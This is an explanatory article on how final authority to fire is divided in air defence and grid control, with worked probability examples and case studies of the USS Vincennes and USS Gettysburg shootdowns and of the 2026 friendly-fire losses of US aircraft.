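# Limits of a single controller with final authority in time-critical military and infrastructure decisions

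## Who holds the last word, and what a controller can see

Air defence, nuclear warning, air traffic control and the running of power grids all require some decisions within seconds or minutes, and the organisations responsible usually settle in advance who will make them. The person, team or machine that decides for such a system and sends it orders is its controller. A controller has final authority, or the last word, over a decision when nobody else can overrule it in the time available. A missile battery can therefore have the last word over a shot even when a general has the right to countermand it, because the general may not hear of the shot until after the launch. Most organisations limit final authority in advance to certain actions, places, times or conditions.

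Controllers seldom directly see the things they decide about. An air-defence officer works from tracks, which are a sensor network's representations of moving objects, each with a position, speed and identity. The identity is inferred and can be wrong. The US military lost four fighters in 2026 to mistakes on its own side, according to its own account, part of which is still preliminary.

### The losses over Kuwait and near Hormuz

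On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected. Two days later US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted by another U.S. aircraft* (2026). CENTCOM added that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had just launched several drones and missiles at commercial shipping and American forces in the area. On the same day the Pentagon's spokesperson announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" in its official vocabulary.

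A full investigation is under way. It is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 before it went down, according to Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*. CENTCOM has confirmed the American error, but its statement does not name the type of the other aircraft. A day before that statement, Iran's military headquarters had said it was a second F-16, citing its own air-defence systems, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*.

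The other three aircraft were F-15E strike fighters, lost over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March, the third day of the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences, which shot the jets down by mistake during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

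"Air defences" can mean a missile battery or a fighter, and CENTCOM has not said which it meant. People familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, but CENTCOM declined to comment during its investigation. Seven months later there was still no official finding to cite, and the 5 October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) relies on CENTCOM's March report for its entry on the three F-15Es.

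In both cases, friendly forces mistakenly targeted American aircraft during or just after an Iranian attack, and nobody stopped it in time. No investigator has said publicly whether the fault lay in the identification, in the permission to fire, or in the links between the people responsible for each. Air-defence forces deliberately separate identification from permission to fire.

### Identifying, committing, engaging

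The US armed forces split the power to shoot into three authorities, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define in *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). Identification authority is the right to declare a track friendly, hostile or unknown. Commit authority is the right to make a unit ready to attack the track, for instance by sending a fighter to intercept it or telling a missile battery to follow it and aim. Engagement authority is the right to order weapons fired. A commander with only commit authority needs further permission before anyone shoots. Where one unit holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the decision to engage remain separate.

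Suppose a radar picks up an aircraft heading for a port and the aircraft does not answer the radio. Controllers classify the track as unknown. The local commander sends two fighters, which uses fuel and draws some attention from other areas but harms nobody. The fighters close in, and what their pilots see may change the classification. The decision whether to fire comes only after that, and a different officer may make it.

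All three authorities pass down a single chain of command. The joint force commander, at the top, directs the whole campaign and normally delegates engagement authority to an area air defence commander. This officer covers the entire theatre and is usually the one who brings most of the air-defence forces and has the communications to manage a battle in real time. In a large theatre the joint force commander can approve a division into regions, and the regions into sectors, each with its own commander. The authorities can be delegated separately. A joint force commander may let sector commanders commit forces but keep engagement authority near the top, so that a junior headquarters does not widen a war by accident. For one weapon, the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States itself from ballistic missiles, only the President can originate permission to fire.

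Final authority passes from one controller to another at each boundary on that map. An enemy aircraft can cross into the next sector during an engagement, or attack a target in one sector from inside another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend a dedicated voice line between neighbouring sectors, and buffer zones in which one sector may authorise fire into the other's airspace. They also recommend keeping friendly air corridors out of range of weapons aimed by eye, because the gunners often have no way of telling where a boundary lies. Allied forces may use slightly different terms and procedures for authorising fire, so the doctrine calls for commanders to standardise and, if possible, rehearse them before the first engagement decision. CENTCOM's account of the Kuwait incident leaves out who held engagement authority over the Kuwaiti unit that fired.

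Asking permission for every shot would be too slow, so commanders also set a weapons control status, a standing order on when crews may fire. Under "weapons free" a crew may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at tracks positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Changing the status from tight to free therefore makes an unidentified aircraft a legitimate target.

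Under every status, unit commanders keep the right and the obligation to respond in self-defence to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The right extends to defending other American forces nearby. The response has to be proportionate, and crews should try to calm the situation first if time allows. This gives a final say to the bottom of the chain, where supervision is hardest. The right applies only when an attack is happening or about to happen, but the crew that wants to fire also judges whether that is so, using the same screens that may have misled it.

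### People in the loop and on it

Under centralised control, a headquarters assigns each target to a missile battery. Under decentralised control, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as the normal mode, it monitors the batteries and steps in only to spread their fire sensibly or to stop a shot at a friendly aircraft. Engineers and lawyers make a similar distinction for machines. A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it in time.

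These labels apply to one decision at a time. Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, and the Patriot missile battery can both classify tracks automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that automatic classification, with "no man in the loop", lightens the workload and speeds up identification when the sky is crowded. They also warn that it can lead to fire at friendly aircraft or civilians, and can protect an enemy whom the system has labelled a friend. An officer who approves a shot at a track that software has marked hostile is in the loop for the engagement but not for the identification. If that marking is the only evidence on the screen, the officer's approval adds little.

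### Why commanders push authority down

The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) divides authority across an air campaign through centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution. Under centralized command, one senior airman answers to the joint force commander for all the Air Force's forces in the theatre. Under distributed control, this officer delegates specified authorities to subordinate commanders, sometimes as far down as a single wing, so that they can plan and run their own operations. Under decentralized execution, the commander sets the mission's purpose, and those carrying it out can change their tasks to achieve what the commander intended. "Control" here is a kind of authority, distinct from battle management, such as a radar aircraft steering fighters towards their targets.

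The main argument for delegation is that communications can fail. A theatre headquarters that makes every decision is an attractive target, and if an enemy destroys it or jams its communications, everyone who depends on it stops. Subordinates nearer the fighting also notice changes earlier and can exploit them. The Air Force therefore favours moving authority in contested conditions to the lowest-level commander who has the staff, equipment and information to do the whole job. Where communications work well, it generally favours keeping authority at the top, where commanders have a wider view. It still prefers central control through the theatre's air operations centre, although it aims to make distributed control a standard arrangement.

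The Air Force acknowledges that subordinates with too little authority may feel driven to exceed it, while those with too much may produce uncoordinated, even chaotic, operations. Its answer is a form of the bounded last word called "conditions-based authorities", which are written into plans in advance and often limited in duration. Yet in the same doctrine, the Air Force complains that recent operations have turned delegation into a contract ("if this happens, you may do that") and asks for more latitude. That argument is persuasive for a wing commander who reroutes a strike, since a bad decision there can often still be corrected. It is much weaker for engagement authority, because nobody can recall most missiles and a narrow contract is about the only check that works at a battery that has lost its links.

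Power grids have a similar hierarchy. In North America a reliability coordinator, the body with authority over a wide area of the grid in an emergency, can order the companies beneath it to change the output of power stations, switch lines or cut off customers. A company must comply unless the order is physically impossible or would endanger people, damage equipment or break the law. At the lowest level, protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second without anyone's approval, much as a crew under attack fires in self-defence. The coordinator also relies on inference, because software called a state estimator calculates the condition of the whole grid from incomplete measurements. If some of those are missing or out of date, the result can be wrong while the screens look normal.

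### The time left to decide

How far down the last word has to go depends largely on a subtraction. The clock starts when a threat first becomes visible and stops at the latest moment when a response would still help. Everything that has to happen in between uses some of it up:

time to decide = warning time − detection − identification − communication − weapon flight time

In one hypothetical case, a cruise missile flies low towards a port defended by a single battery. If the radar mast and the missile are both about 25 metres above the surface, the curvature of the earth hides the missile until it is about 40 km away. It travels at 250 metres a second, roughly the speed of an airliner, and the battery must hit it at least 5 km out. That leaves 35 km of flight, or 140 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to confirm a track, identification by radio query and comparison with known flights takes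 40, and reporting to the sector commander and getting an order back takes 30. The interceptor needs another 10 seconds to cover its 5 km, which leaves the commander 50 seconds to decide. The table repeats the calculation for a missile twice as fast, and for a battery that holds engagement authority itself and so does not need to wait for an order. The figures are illustrative.

| Seconds | 250 m/s, sector decides | 250 m/s, battery decides | 500 m/s, sector decides | 500 m/s, battery decides |
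|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 140 | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Detection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Identification | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Communication | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Weapon flight | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Left to decide** | **50** | **80** | **−20** | **10** |

Delegating the decision to the battery is convenient but not necessary against the slower missile. The sector commander has a better view than the battery and nearly a minute to use it, so there is a fair case for keeping the decision there. But the faster missile would be past the point where stopping it helps by the time the sector commander's order reached the battery. Only someone at the battery can make the final decision in time, whatever the organisation chart shows.

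Ten seconds is not much for the battery either. It is perhaps enough to read a display and press a button, which makes a human on the loop a rather nominal safeguard. The obvious way to gain time is to shorten the 40-second identification. Software that classified the track in 5 seconds would leave the battery 45 seconds and even the sector commander 15, but automatic identification would sacrifice whatever accuracy the longer process provided.

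### How a good sensor misleads

A sensor's accuracy is easy to misinterpret when hostile tracks are rare. Suppose that 1 track in 50 is hostile, and that a sensor is right 95% of the time whether the track is hostile or not. If the sensor reads "hostile", the chance that the track really is hostile is 28%, though most people would put it near 95%.

Counting makes the reason plain. Among 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile and 980 are not. The sensor flags 19 of the 20. It also flags 5% of the 980, which is 49. Of the 68 tracks it marks as hostile, therefore, only 19 are. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

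P(hostile | "hostile" reading) = (0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 / 0.068 ≈ 0.28

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any reading, the odds are 1 to 49 that the track is hostile. A hostile reading is 19 times as likely from a hostile track as from a harmless one (0.95 divided by 0.05), so the odds become 19 to 49. A second hostile reading from an independent sensor of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again, giving 361 to 49, or a probability of 88%.

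That last step assumes that the two readings are independent. If the second is a copy of the first, it will always agree, so it multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 28%. Partial copying also weakens the evidence, more than one might expect. If the second reading copies the first in half of cases and is independent in the rest, two hostile readings give a probability of only about 42%.

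Copies are common in modern air defence because its networks are built to share tracks. American and allied ships, aircraft and batteries exchange them over a data network called Link 16. If one ship labels a track hostile, the label can appear on a dozen displays within seconds. An officer who sees it there and then hears it from a neighbouring unit may feel twice as sure, even though both reports come from the same reading. Some copying is deliberate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a method called formation assessment, in which controllers apply the identity of one aircraft to others flying in support of it. They call it "guilt by association" and warn that it raises the risk both of shooting at friends and of sparing enemies.

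Repeating a test can also copy the first result without adding new evidence. Friendly military aircraft carry IFF (identification friend or foe), a transponder that automatically answers a coded radio query. An aircraft whose transponder is broken or switched off will fail the query every time, so five failures are hardly stronger evidence than one. A former US fighter pilot, speaking to Air & Space Forces Magazine about the Kuwait shootdown, said that the usual remedy for a missing friendly reply is to go and look, and that a silent transponder does not justify firing without some sign of hostile intent. A visual check is valuable because it relies on the aircraft's shape rather than its radio equipment, so whatever silenced the transponder is unlikely to affect the result.

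The share of tracks that are hostile matters as much as the sensor's accuracy. If 1 track in 5 is hostile, a single hostile reading means an 83% chance that the track is hostile. A force that has just come under attack has good reason to raise its estimate of that share. Kuwait's force was in that position, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before the F-15Es went down. But a controller who assumes 1 in 5 when the truth is 1 in 50 will be 83% sure of a hostile reading that is right only 28% of the time, and the display won't show the mistake. The investigation will have to establish whether anything like this happened over Kuwait.

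Demanding more evidence lets more enemies through. If crews fire on one hostile reading, then among the 1,000 tracks they shoot at 19 enemies and 49 others, and one enemy gets through. If they wait for two independent readings, they shoot at 18 enemies and two or three others, and two enemies get through. Most people would accept that trade if the enemy were a small drone, but they might refuse it if the second enemy carried a nuclear warhead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that under a mass attack, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, a commander may have to tolerate weaker identification and more friendly fire so that nothing gets through. They leave the choice to the commander, but choosing well depends on estimating the starting odds that a track is hostile, which nobody can do very precisely during a raid.

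Fighting at close quarters makes the second reading harder to get. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that an unnamed US official told CNN near misses between friendly forces have been common in the Strait of Hormuz, because defending ships means flying close to drones and missiles, where "it's hard to tell what's what". This is one official's description, not a finding about the F-16, but it is consistent with the short time available. Controllers can often identify aircraft by keeping friendly ones to agreed heights and routes and suspecting any that stray, but a fighter chasing a drone has to follow it wherever it goes. The controller then has to rely on the transponder and a visual check by the pilot, which takes time. There may be time for that check in 50 seconds, but a controller with only 10 has to decide on the first reading.

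## Warship captains: Vincennes in 1988 and Gettysburg in 2024

A warship's captain usually has the authority to fire its missiles and makes that decision in a windowless room. On an American cruiser this is the combat information center, where sailors watch the radar, query IFF transponders, listen to several radio circuits and report to the captain. From such rooms, the captains of two Aegis cruisers ordered missiles fired at aircraft that posed no threat to them. On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from its own aircraft carrier over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy has released an investigation of each case, so outsiders can trace how sensor readings led to the launches, which they cannot yet do for the aircraft lost in 2026.

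### Iran Air 655

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and its captains had recent reasons to fire early. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles in 1987, the United States revised its rules to make clear that a captain need not wait for the enemy to shoot first. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that crews also knew Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civil aircraft. Intelligence officers had warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July holiday, and on 2 July another American ship warned off an Iranian F-14.

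Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The times below come from the official inquiry and a U.S. Naval Institute case study.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:39 | Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes asks for permission to fire on the gunboats |
| 09:40 | Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery cross into Iranian waters |
| 09:41 | The task force staff in Bahrain grant permission |
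| 09:42 | The gunboats turn towards the cruiser |
| 09:43 | Vincennes opens fire with its forward gun |
| 09:47 | Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, begins its take-off from Bandar Abbas |
| 09:53:45 | The airliner is about 15 nautical miles away, and the altitude reaching Rogers is still correct |
| 09:54:05 | Rogers gives the order to fire |

The gun battle took up much of the crew's attention. One of Vincennes's gun mounts was out of action, so the ship was manoeuvring hard to keep the other pointed at the boats, at one point making a full turn at 30 knots. An Iranian patrol aircraft about 60 miles away was well placed to pass target data to an attacker. Rogers also had tactical command of two other ships, Elmer Montgomery and the frigate USS Sides. When he learned of an aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas at five or six miles a minute, he had less than five minutes to decide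 how to respond.

The crew first labelled the track "unidentified assumed hostile", a label it would keep unless evidence cleared it. They then made an IFF query. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft also use, while Mode II is purely military. Iran Air 655 was transmitting a Mode III code from a series that marked commercial flights. But the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

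The Airbus was not transmitting in Mode II, so the reply must have come from somewhere else. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and thought another aircraft might have sent it. The query system accepts replies only from a chosen distance, known as the range gate. The sailor had set the gate on Bandar Abbas, and it would not follow the airliner unless somebody moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry signals unusually far, so a military aircraft near the airfield may have answered the query meant for the airliner. One officer suggested that the track might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

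The last error was about altitude. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the sailor who passed tactical information to Rogers reported that it was descending, then repeated the report. The airliner had climbed continuously since take-off, as the ship's own tapes recorded, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. Rogers had 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

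Three other crew members also believed that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached this view independently. If they had only heard the first report, their agreement was not further evidence that it was correct. Crowe called the misreading the most puzzling mistake. He found that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate, but he wanted engineers to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Without that, someone had to notice the trend in a changing altitude number during a gun battle.

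### Warnings, and a second opinion aboard Sides

Vincennes and Sides tried to warn the aircraft off by radio, on the military and international distress frequencies. The pilot, Mohsen Rezaian, never answered. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he was probably listening to the approach controller at Bandar Abbas and to air traffic control in Tehran. Even on the right frequency, he might not have realised that the calls were for him. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one call was unmistakably meant for the airliner. Sides made that call about 40 seconds before the launch. An attacker would have had no reason to answer either, so the silence did little to show whether the aircraft was hostile.

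Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, and the Link-11 data link gave its captain, David Carlson, almost the same picture Rogers had. Carlson saw the aircraft at around 3,000 feet and 350 knots and thought it unremarkable. His crew detected no radar emissions from it. He had them point a missile-guidance radar at it, the usual way of making Iranian military aircraft turn back, but the aircraft kept coming. An airliner would also have kept flying, because it carries nothing that can detect such a radar.

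Carlson told his officers that the track was not a threat because the aircraft was climbing, slow and well within range of his missiles, and he knew of no precedent for an F-14 attack on ships. He then heard Rogers tell headquarters that he would shoot at 20 miles. Carlson went through his reasons again and began to doubt them, because Vincennes had Aegis and an intelligence team aboard. "He must know something I don't know," he recalled thinking. Rogers waited until the aircraft was 11 miles away, about a minute and a half after it passed 20 miles, and Carlson was still trying to work out why he was wrong when Vincennes fired. At almost the same instant, technicians elsewhere in Carlson's combat information center recognised the transponder code as commercial.

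Carlson could not have ordered Rogers to stop, because Rogers had tactical command of Carlson's frigate, Sides. He could have spoken up, and he later accepted some responsibility for not pressing for a second look. Four weeks earlier, his predecessor, Robert Hattan, had protested by radio when Rogers ordered Sides to close up behind an Iranian warship that was searching a merchant vessel. The headquarters in Bahrain took Sides out of Rogers's control and told Vincennes to back off. Hattan was arguing about where two ships should sail, and a superior had time to listen and decide. Carlson would have had about 90 seconds to persuade Rogers or the headquarters, with data he assumed were worse than Rogers's.

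Carlson had no sensor that Vincennes lacked. His opinion was valuable because he was a second person reading nearly the same data, without a gun battle around him or a colleague telling him that the aircraft was diving. A second reader can catch a misreading even if both people depend on the same radar.

### The inquiry and its critics

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and Crowe defended Rogers in his endorsement of it. Crowe concluded that the shootdown was a regrettable accident involving no culpable conduct aboard Vincennes, and that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had started the fight at sea and let an airliner fly into it. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported, but it promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. Crowe also recommended that the officer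 in charge of target reports confirm any sudden change, such as a reported descent, before the captain acted on it.

Crowe considered whether each error had been critical. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. A Mode III code proved little, because an attacker could use one as a disguise, and Iranian F-4s had threatened American ships that April without transmitting any code. Even the correct altitude would probably not have shown that the aircraft was harmless, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack.

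Each of these arguments is reasonable alone, but both errors made an attack seem more likely, and their effects multiply. Suppose Rogers would otherwise have thought an attack as likely as not. Suppose also that a military code and a descent each triple the odds of an attacker versus an airliner, while a civil code and a climb each cut those odds to a third. With both errors, he is 90% sure of an attack. Correcting only one lowers that to 50%, and a captain with seconds left might still fire. Correcting both lowers it to 10%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how Crowe could be right about each mistake separately and wrong about their combined effect.

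Some of the remaining evidence was also more ambiguous than Crowe acknowledged in his endorsement. He listed the lack of definitive electronic emissions among the problems Rogers could not resolve, but Carlson took it as a reason to think the aircraft was harmless. Crowe stressed that the aircraft was heading straight for Vincennes, but the cruiser was close to the airliner's route to Dubai. The aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, which Rogers thought unusual for a commercial flight, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. A crew that had started by assuming the aircraft was probably an airliner could have fitted most of these facts to that view as well.

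The public also heard the mistaken version first, when Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its normal corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour.

Later critics focused on why Rogers had so little time. As the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out, the unclassified report does not mention that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. It also omits when the gunboats turned towards the cruiser, which was one minute after Rogers had permission to fire. Crowe disclosed that time to Congress in 1992. Vincennes had gone north because the pilot of its helicopter reported coming under fire. The pilot conceded under oath that he had flown within two or three miles of the boats,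 despite an order to stay at least four miles away. Carlson asked why Rogers had sought permission to fire. If the boats were so threatening, Carlson argued, Rogers did not need it, and if he wanted to retaliate for the shots at his helicopter, he could have attacked them at any time. Rogers replied that he had been trained to ask.

Carlson is not a neutral witness. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported that he had criticised the ship in print a year after the shootdown, writing that restraint was not its strong point and that other crews called it "Robo Cruiser". But the times on the cruiser's tapes don't depend on his opinion of Rogers. Crowe's defence is strongest for the last half minute, when Rogers had to rely on what his crew told him, and much weaker for the quarter of an hour before, when he could still choose whether to take an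 air-defence cruiser into a gunfight near a busy airport. The roughly 35 people in his combat information center were young and new to combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. They had practised picking out a hostile aircraft among commercial flights, but that day they had to do it during a surface battle.

### A cruiser that had lost touch with its carrier

In December 2024, Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser therefore needed to know the carrier's aircraft and their habits. But the two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, according to Air Force Times, which drew on the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. In the 45 days before the shootdown, Gettysburg operated with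 the group on only seven. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling tankers had already cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had ticked items off a list and never had a chance to find out what did not work.

The equipment that should have made up for this was unreliable. Link 16 had been deteriorating for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several kinds of intermittent fault in the IFF system. Some replies on the screens were out of date. Replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that identifies American and allied military aircraft, did not always appear, and others did not match tracks from the group's shared radar network. The strike group did little about these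 problems, and the sailors on duty when Gettysburg fired did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at around 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning them, and many of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the strike group reassigned some of its strike aircraft to defend the ships. Captain Justin Hodges of Gettysburg told investigators that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise his concern. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

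Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired at 11.25 p.m., so the long outage did not by itself hide the returning jets. The outage probably did more to confuse the crew about who was still in the air, and the link continued to perform poorly after it was restored. In the final stretch before the ship fired, a new watch was taking over in the combat information center. One of the cruiser's helicopters was landing, which required the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. Some radio messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged, and the crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed.

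Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still returning to the carrier and appeared as unknown on the screens of the cruiser Gettysburg. The crew took them for cruise missiles. According to Business Insider, the crew was unsure whether the Houthi attack had ended, so another missile was quite plausible. The tracks' direction could not have shown which they were, because a missile aimed at the carrier and a jet about to land on it would both be heading toward it.

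How strongly a silent transponder suggests an enemy depends on whether the IFF equipment works. Suppose that during a raid 1 in 5 unidentified tracks is hostile, and that an enemy never sends a friendly reply. If a working IFF system misses 1 in 20 friendly replies, silence is 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, and a silent track has an 83% chance of being hostile. If faults hide the replies of half of all friends, silence is only twice as likely from an enemy, and the chance falls to 33%, though the crew's screen looks the same. A crew that is certain every friendly aircraft has landed will not make this calculation, because it has already ruled out a friend whose reply was missed.

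*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO before the investigation came out, describes the last safeguard. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it using unnamed sources. He explained that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire on a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. It will fire if no reply arrives, so the safeguard relied on the same faulty equipment as the original identification. Eyer added that under the alert in force, the ships were to kill anything they had not positively identified as friendly, much like a "weapons free" order, which made a missing reply almost a reason to shoot.

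### Two missiles and five minutes of silence

Gettysburg fired two missiles at two Super Hornets within about a minute. The first jet was serving as a tanker, and its two crew members watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected shortly before it struck. Rescuers recovered both. The crew of the second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and another missile coming. The pilot lit the afterburners with a hand on the ejection handle and decided to wait one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the water. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

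The strike group's admiral and the battle watch captain, who acts for the admiral in the command centre, could have stopped the cruiser from firing. They were "on the loop" under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which the cruiser could fire without asking but its superiors could cancel the order.

The strike group staff had their first sign of trouble at 11.25 p.m., when their lawyer noticed blue markings, which denote friendly forces, on a track the group had been treating as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible attack on friendly forces. Word spread among the staff, but Air Force Times reported that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left the ship within the first minute or so. The delay cannot explain the first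 shot, but it meant that nobody above the cruiser was actively trying to prevent a second or a third.

Ordering a cease-fire is risky when real missiles may be coming. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 km in a minute, and the group had just fought off two. But the staff had heard an American voice on the radio and had a friendly marking on the screen, so they had much more than a vague suspicion to act on. The battle watch captain could have stopped fire at those tracks and left the ships free to shoot at others. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge should have stepped in to stop the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

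They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but failed to provide "formal forceful backup". This is the Navy's term for the duty to challenge a superior who seems to be making a mistake, and to keep doing so until the superior responds. Eyer's sources described three people who knew or could have known that the jet was friendly. One operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply, but the crew then lost the aircraft while the radar coverage was down and misidentified it when it reappeared. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions and apparently reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but did not persist.

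These details come from anonymous sources, and the published findings do not confirm all of them, but they fit the investigators' judgement that the knowledge existed and failed to reach Hodges with enough force. In a foreword to *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017), Charles Vandepeer, an Australian air force reservist, argues that the most junior member of a team may know most about a particular system, so an organisation has to give that person the confidence to speak up. Training can help with confidence, but a warning also needs a channel that works. A sailor who reports by pressing a button has little reason to shout if the console does not show that the message has not been delivered.

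### Blame for the Gettysburg shots

The investigators blamed Hodges most heavily. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. According to The Washington Times (2025), that information included several data points that should have shown the aircraft was friendly. The investigators concluded that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reported that they also criticised people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and trusting the ship's technology too much.

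The same investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside Hodges's control, had limited what he could do. The Navy's public summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), names no individual as responsible for the shootdown and attributes it to too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. When he signed off on the findings, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given its equipment and proficiency. He believed an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better backup.

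Eyer had already warned against letting the captain take the blame alone. He wrote that the Navy delivered the ship's command software with faults that could delay IFF replies, position reports and electronic-warfare messages, and did not tell the crew. He called the shootdown inevitable once those faults coincided. That seems too strong, because he also wrote that the crew might have avoided the shot by following their own procedures. Navy officials later confirmed part of his account, telling TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

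Hodges left the ship in January 2025, after a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not disclose whether the Navy removed him for cause. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action against everyone involved, ranging from the loss of a watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but felt no obligation to publish the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Navy held people accountable as far up the chain of command as Wikoff's admission extended.

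Hodges and his superiors can both be to blame. Hodges had final authority over the missiles, and he was wrong to treat two tracks as certain enemies when his ship's identification equipment had a long record of faults. Wikoff and the strike group's commanders had weeks to make other decisions, such as whether to repair the IFF system before relying on it, or whether a cruiser that had barely worked with its carrier should run the group's air defence. They left such problems unresolved, and no captain could have made up for that in a minute.

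### Misread sensors and broken links

The Navy judged the two captains by different standards, and judged Hodges more harshly even though his shot killed nobody. Crowe defended Rogers's decision on the basis of what Rogers believed at the time, which he found left the captain "no other prudent or responsible course". The Gettysburg investigators measured Hodges against all the information available to him, including what his team and equipment had failed to give him. Rogers would very probably have failed that test, since his own ship had the correct altitude and the civil transponder code. Hodges seems to have sincerely believed that missiles were coming, which would have given him a fair defence under Crowe's standard.

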